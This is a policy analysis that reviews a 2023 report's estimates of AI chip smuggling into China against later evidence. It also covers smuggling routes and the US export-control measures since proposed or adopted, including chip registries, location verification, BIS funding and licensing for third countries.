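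The assumption about how many chips each vendor sells is the weakest part of the model. Grunewald and Fist write that press reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips, close to the 2023 forecast. They assumed a higher average because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest smugglers might avoid reporters. Both reasons are good, but the estimate depends heavily on how common such large sellers are.

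Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, then used the 2024 figure to estimate smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI gives the estimates in numbers of chips, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Estimate | Year | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
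| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

ChinaTalk's interval is surprisingly narrow. Its upper end is about three times its lower end, compared with 40 times for the estimate Zakaria started from.

Epoch AI estimated the same total in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the number diverted abroad should roughly match the number sold in China.

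For the first method, Epoch AI listed diversions alleged in indictments and news reports. The list contains about 157,000 chips, equal in computing capacity to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI then allowed for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived. For instance, it counted between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed. Finally, it divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thought investigators and journalists had detected.

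A rough version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that share. With the midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed, the list shrinks to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, about 150,000 remain. Dividing by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, close to the 530,000 it reports for this method. But its range for the detection rate is 10% to 80%, which gives results from 1.5 million down to 190,000. Uncertainty about the detection rate therefore accounts for nearly all of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the method, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

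Epoch AI had no data on how often chip smuggling is detected, so it drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expected a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to smugglers who have never been caught.

The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by their sales, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors. It gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averaged simulated results from both methods, with more weight on the first, and estimated 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging raises the median somewhat and narrows the interval. Since the two methods share some cases and may count some of the same chips, they probably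 confirm each other less than the narrower interval suggests.

The agreement between the three sets of estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share data. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's number. Epoch AI took its vendor counts for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from Grunewald and Fist, and it thanks them and Zakaria for feedback. The list of alleged diversions is the most independent evidence, but it supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips only if the Supermicro allegations are largely true or most smuggling goes undetected.

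### How well the 2023 estimate did

A total of 280,000 chips is near the 98th percentile of Grunewald and Aird's log-normal distribution, just above the upper end of their 95% interval. Even Epoch AI's lower bound of 110,000 is at about the 95th percentile. Grunewald and Aird gave a 20% chance to more than 25,000 chips, and smuggling very probably passed that threshold. That alone would not be very surprising, but a total of 280,000 or more, which had about a 2% chance on their distribution, would suggest that something was wrong with the estimate.

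Grunewald and Aird's estimate was too low, even though they attached conditions that raised it, such as a deliberate attempt at large-scale smuggling. Without those conditions, their forecast would have been lower and further off.

Changes in the export controls help explain why smuggling grew so early. Grunewald and Aird thought large-scale smuggling was unlikely before Nvidia released its next generation of chips, probably in 2024 or 2025, because Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule ended those sales, and the H20 restriction later removed another legal option. These changes explain the quantity smuggled less well, because the estimate already assumed that people would try hard to smuggle chips.

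Greater chip supply doesn't explain much of the difference either. Grunewald and Aird's median was only about 0.1% of the cutting-edge chips they expected Nvidia to make in 2025, while Epoch AI's median for smuggled computing capacity is about 3% of the world's stock. A stock of computing capacity isn't directly comparable to a year's production of chips, but the gap between these shares is too large for higher production alone to explain.

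More importantly, smuggling became a commercial market. In their October 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald wrote that independent entrepreneurs seemed to be behind most smuggling, and they expected more formal, large-scale efforts later. The market grew, but the known diversions still went through middlemen, who can sell the chips openly because doing so is legal in China. Grunewald and Aird had imagined smugglers who limited the number of front companies so that nobody would notice a pattern. Independent sellers have little reason to limit their own activity to protect other sellers. Still, Grunewald and Aird's definition of state-linked smugglers included people whom the Chinese state merely tolerated, so an open market arguably meets their condition.

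The best explanation is that Grunewald and Aird set some of their central values too low, above all the size of orders. They assumed that a cloud company acting as a front would buy 8,000 chips a year, with an upper bound of 60,000. The buyer in the Supermicro case got about 40,000 a year, and Megaspeed imported more than that. By 2025, Grunewald and Fist had raised the range to between 10,000 and 100,000. Grunewald and Aird had also lowered their overall figure partly because they suspected smuggling was harder than it looked, but the later cases suggest it was easier than they thought.

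### Which routes smugglers used

Grunewald and Aird were more accurate about routes. They expected most smuggling to go through third countries, and nearly every case with a known route did. Their list of ten likely countries included Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam, India and Taiwan, which all appear in the court cases, investigations or trade records. One exception is Japan, which was not on the list. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia often shipped Supermicro servers or Nvidia chips to Hong Kong, and that the goods then crossed the border to Shenzhen.

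The two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also resemble Grunewald and Aird's second scenario, in which a few front companies place large orders. Together they make up about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list, or about four-fifths. Large cases are probably easier to notice, so their true share may be smaller. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist still thought it 75% likely that small sellers had been the only major pathway in 2024, because most reporting until then was about small sellers.

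Some smugglers combined the two approaches. In a case reported by The Information, a Chinese company wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company with its own website and email address, then rented space in a data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks after they arrived.

Front companies have also turned up in the United States, where Grunewald and Aird thought they were less promising for smugglers. Janford Realtor and Hao Global are two examples. Court records described by Fortune (2026) also allege that in March 2024 a New York marketing executive drafted a pitch for partners in the chip trade that included help with a fake front company. His business partner allegedly told him to remove every mention of China. But Janford Realtor and Hao Global allegedly or admittedly got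 only about 2,200 chips to China, less than 2% of the total on Epoch AI's list, even though US-based smugglers are likely to be overrepresented because American prosecutors can reach people at home more easily than abroad. Law enforcement also stopped two of the four shipments in the Janford case, which fits Grunewald and Aird's view that domestic buyers were easier to catch.

Nvidia says its customers and partners must "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Grunewald and Fist accept that the company has reasons to oppose smuggling, since the US government could respond by closing more markets to it. But they argue that the law gives exporters little reason to find out where their chips end up, because criminal liability requires a wilful violation. Nvidia does inspect some customers. The $120 million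 order was large enough to require a visit by its staff, but the broker had prepared the data centre for them.

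## What the report recommended and what the United States has done since

Grunewald and Aird recommended six measures against chip smuggling. They had high confidence in two, a registry of exported AI chips and a larger budget for BIS. They thought the other four deserved further study: stricter due diligence by exporters, licences for exports to likely smuggling routes, an interagency programme, and end-user checks in Southeast Asia. The list came from a private memo by Grunewald and Tim Fist, who had considered about ten measures and consulted experts in government and industry.

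By early December 2026, BIS required licences to export chips to most of the countries that Grunewald and Aird had named as likely smuggling routes, and Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The report did not necessarily influence either change. The US government was already planning to extend licensing to more countries before the report came out.

### A registry of exported chips

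When Grunewald and Aird wrote, BIS did not know where exported AI chips were or who was supposed to own them. Under their proposal, anyone who exported or reexported controlled chips, or transferred them within a foreign country, would tell BIS each chip's model, serial number, end user, and the building where it was meant to be. BIS could keep this information in a database or even a spreadsheet.

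With a registry, an inspector visiting a data centre would know which chips to look for. That would have been useful with Megaspeed, which reportedly imported far more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Grunewald and Aird also thought a registry would give early warning of smuggling, so BIS would have less need to restrict whole countries.

BIS has run a similar scheme before. In 1996 the US government began requiring exporters to report shipments of certain high-performance computers, and Congress extended the requirement in its defence bill for 1998, but the rule is no longer in use. Opponents of the computer controls argued, as critics of the chip controls do today, that technology was overtaking the controls, that buyers could link many weaker machines together, and that lost sales would slow American research. The precedent shows that BIS can demand such reports, but Grunewald and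 Aird don't say whether the reports helped it catch anyone.

A list of chips would not stop a smuggler who was willing to lie, so the proposal relies on random inspections. BIS would periodically pick chips from the registry and either visit them or have their owners mail them in at short notice. It would need surprisingly few checks. If 10,000 of 1 million registered chips are missing, each check has a 1% chance of picking a missing one, and the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

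1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This reaches 90% at about 230 checks. Grunewald and Aird give a figure of 500, which would in fact provide more than 99% confidence. Their figure for a larger stock of chips also fits 99%, so they probably stated the wrong confidence level:

| Registered chips | Missing chips | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence | Report's figure for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 230 | 459 | 500 |
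| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 4,600 |

The mistake makes the proposal look about twice as demanding as it is. For comparison, BIS's officers abroad made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021.

The calculation assumes that an inspector always notices when a chip is missing. If replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case fooled inspectors half the time, BIS would need about 460 checks for 90% confidence instead of 230. Having owners mail chips in would make replicas less useful, because BIS could test whether the chips worked. BIS would also have to investigate any missing chip before concluding that it was smuggled, because the owner might have moved or resold it legally.

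Grunewald and Aird expected cloud companies to object to so much central monitoring. They answered that nearly all controlled chips belong to companies rather than individuals, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already tracks some devices containing radioactive material. They expected each exporting company to need about one full-time employee for the work, because the big vendors already record their sales in software. Fist estimated that the registry and inspections together would cost BIS $10 million to $12 million a year, mostly for staff. That is 5% or 6% of BIS's 2023 budget.

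Incomplete data is a more serious problem. BIS can't sample a chip that nobody reported, and a registry of exports wouldn't include chips sold inside the United States. US front companies such as Hao Global could therefore avoid the registry. To close this gap, Grunewald and Aird suggested that BIS could require reports of all sales, but they weren't sure BIS had the authority.

Grunewald and Aird also suggested that BIS could start with reporting alone and add inspections once it suspected moderate or large-scale smuggling. This would be cheaper, but they thought BIS might not suspect large-scale smuggling within the first year, so the registry would be weaker when it was most useful.

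### Location tracking and whistleblower rewards

In 2023, Grunewald and Aird mentioned location tracking built into chips only in passing, as a "more severe alternative" to a registry. By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist were recommending location verification, along with rewards for whistleblowers. They had come to think the problem was much larger, and their CNAS (2025) paper estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of China's computing capacity for training AI, with a median of 10%. They also urged policymakers to find out how much smuggling was taking place.

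One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. That rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler could only delay the reply. However, the method requires chips secure enough that no other device can reply for them.

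Whistleblower rewards need no new technology. A smuggling scheme usually involves brokers, freight companies and data-centre staff, any of whom might report it if the reward were large enough. Rewards could help uncover schemes that inspectors don't know to look for, including those in which the chips left the United States under false names.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could mean facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chips themselves. The choice matters because a front company could sign a false attestation, and might pass an inspection with replica chips, but neither would produce a signal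 from where the real chips are supposed to be.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

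Nvidia's later actions make his account more believable. At the end of November 2026, it announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Grunewald and Aird imagined smugglers using this kind of company as a front.

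On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling Scott's support "a significant endorsement". Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

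### More money for BIS

Grunewald and Aird proposed raising BIS's budget by about $50 million a year. They thought this would substantially reduce the chance of large-scale smuggling, partly by paying for the registry and other measures on their list. It would also pay for more investigations and better data analysis. Allen and colleagues (2022) had proposed a similar increase of $44.6 million.

BIS's 2023 budget was $191 million, including $36 million for a programme that polices imports of foreign technology. Another $50 million would have increased the rest of the budget by about a third. Grunewald and Aird argued that $50 million was small compared with the roughly $37 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act had set aside for advanced chip production. They noted that the National Endowment for the Arts had a larger budget than BIS.

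For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $313 million for BIS, $122 million more than in 2023. That increase is more than twice the one Grunewald and Aird had proposed, although Congress will decide the final amount. A larger budget alone would not enable BIS to locate the chips, and BIS could easily spend the money on other work, such as enforcing the controls on Russia.

### Due diligence by exporters

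Grunewald and Aird thought buying the chips was the riskiest step for smugglers. They proposed that BIS require a licence for certain sales and normally grant it if the exporter checked the buyer carefully. For example, BIS could require exporters to inspect the buyer's offices and data centre, or to have staff in the United States approve the sale. It could also require sales contracts to prohibit buyers from reselling the chips without a licence, so that a buyer who did so could face a lawsuit as well as prosecution.

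This would take up time for exporters and BIS's licensing staff. To limit the burden, Grunewald and Aird suggested applying it only to likely smuggling routes or to large orders, such as those over 100 or 1,000 chips. The lower threshold would be safer, since a threshold of 1,000 would miss most of the shell companies in their first scenario.

Approval by American staff was meant to guard against local employees who would break the law to make a sale. Grunewald and Aird cited a Turkish subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway that had sold goods to Iran. But such approval would not help if someone senior were involved in the smuggling, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

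BIS introduced a due-diligence rule for AI chips in January 2025, but aimed it at the factories that make and package chips, not at the companies that sell them to data centres. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is closer to the report's recommendation. It requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers, including whether each customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by anyone in China.

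BIS has been slower to act on the related problem of blacklisted companies buying through subsidiaries that are not themselves on the list. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

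### Licences for third countries

Grunewald and Aird also proposed that BIS require licences for chip exports to the countries smugglers would most likely use, and judge each application on its merits. This would give BIS information about buyers and let it refuse suspicious sales. It would also give those countries' governments a reason to improve their own enforcement. To reduce the work, BIS could review each buyer once and then let that buyer order any number of chips, as BIS already did for some exports of encryption products.

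Within two weeks of the report's publication, BIS issued a rule that extended licensing to more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all three of them on Grunewald and Aird's list of ten. The rule took effect in November 2023. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. Alibaba, for example, could not now fill a data centre in Indonesia with H100s without a licence.

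In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with different tiers of countries, and restricted exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026.

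The rule that removed it took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says all five have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), as Grunewald and Aird had suggested. Of the ten countries on their list, only India, the Philippines and Taiwan still had no such requirement.

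Buyers in the five countries do not need a licence if they or their parent company are headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. These reports resemble a small part of the proposed registry. But smugglers might exploit the exemption by setting up a front company in the United States and having its foreign subsidiary order the chips. How well the rule works will depend partly on whether BIS checks the reports.

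The rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Grunewald and Aird had left out of their estimate. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing performance than 2,500 chips that just meet the 2022 performance threshold. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company meets reporting requirements.

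Nvidia stopped shipping chips to the four Southeast Asian countries within about a week, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). This should make smuggling through them harder, but it also cuts off legitimate customers. Grunewald and Aird had hoped that a registry would make such broad restrictions less necessary, but BIS imposed the restrictions before there was a registry.

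BIS had meanwhile loosened the rules for some direct sales to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license chips such as the H200. BIS would now consider applications case by case if the exporter met conditions including third-party testing in the United States and checks on the customer, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Legal sales could reduce demand for smuggled chips, as Grunewald and Aird thought sales of the A800 and H800 had done. But by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, so the effect is probably small. Chinese buyers who want the newer Blackwell chips still have a reason to turn to smugglers.

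### An interagency programme and checks in Southeast Asia

Grunewald and Aird also suggested a permanent programme to monitor the AI chip supply chain, look for diverted chips and help with investigations. BIS would lead it, with staff from agencies such as the FBI and the CIA. Several joint bodies already existed, including the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which BIS and the Justice Department had set up in February 2023, but Grunewald and Aird said none focused on AI chips. An export enforcement expert had also told them that agencies compete to lead prestigious cases and often give little help when another agency is in charge.

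Other parts of the government have since become more involved in chip policy. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule. That was cooperation on one regulation, whereas Grunewald and Aird wanted specialists to study the supply chain for years.

Finally, Grunewald and Aird recommended encouraging Southeast Asian governments to verify buyers themselves, with training from BIS. The United States could offer something in return through a trade agreement, but they warned that negotiations could take years. They also mentioned that other researchers had proposed threatening countries with sanctions in response to chip smuggling into Russia, but they did not endorse the idea.

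Malaysia has done part of this. Since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, EconoTimes reported. In November 2026 its trade ministry was checking whether a company called Speedmatrix had lawfully reexported chips it had imported. Requiring export permits is different from checking buyers, and a smuggler who mislabels a server may never apply for a permit.

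The United States has relied more on threats than Grunewald and Aird advised. They had considered recommending penalties for countries where many chips went missing but decided against it. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

### Relations with China and the expected effect

Grunewald and Aird did not expect stronger enforcement to noticeably worsen relations between the United States and China. They argued that new export controls can damage relations, but that governments accept each other's efforts to stop smuggling as "fair game". One of their reviewers, who knew more about China and international relations than they did, disagreed that the controls affect relations more than their enforcement does. Even if Grunewald and Aird are right, their argument covers chip inspections but not their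 proposal to require licences for seven more countries, which would change the controls themselves.

Grunewald and Aird expected all six measures together to cut the chance of large-scale smuggling from one in five to one in twenty or less, but they gave no calculation for this. The sampling arithmetic offers some support, since even a modest number of inspections would probably reveal that thousands of registered chips were missing. It does not show how much the other measures would add.

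Grunewald and Aird had in mind measures that would cut the chance of more than 25,000 chips being smuggled to one in twenty. If the spread of their distribution stayed the same, its median would have to fall from 5,500 chips to about 1,200, so the measures would have to prevent almost four-fifths of the smuggling. The same proportional reduction in the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would still leave about 60,000 reaching China.
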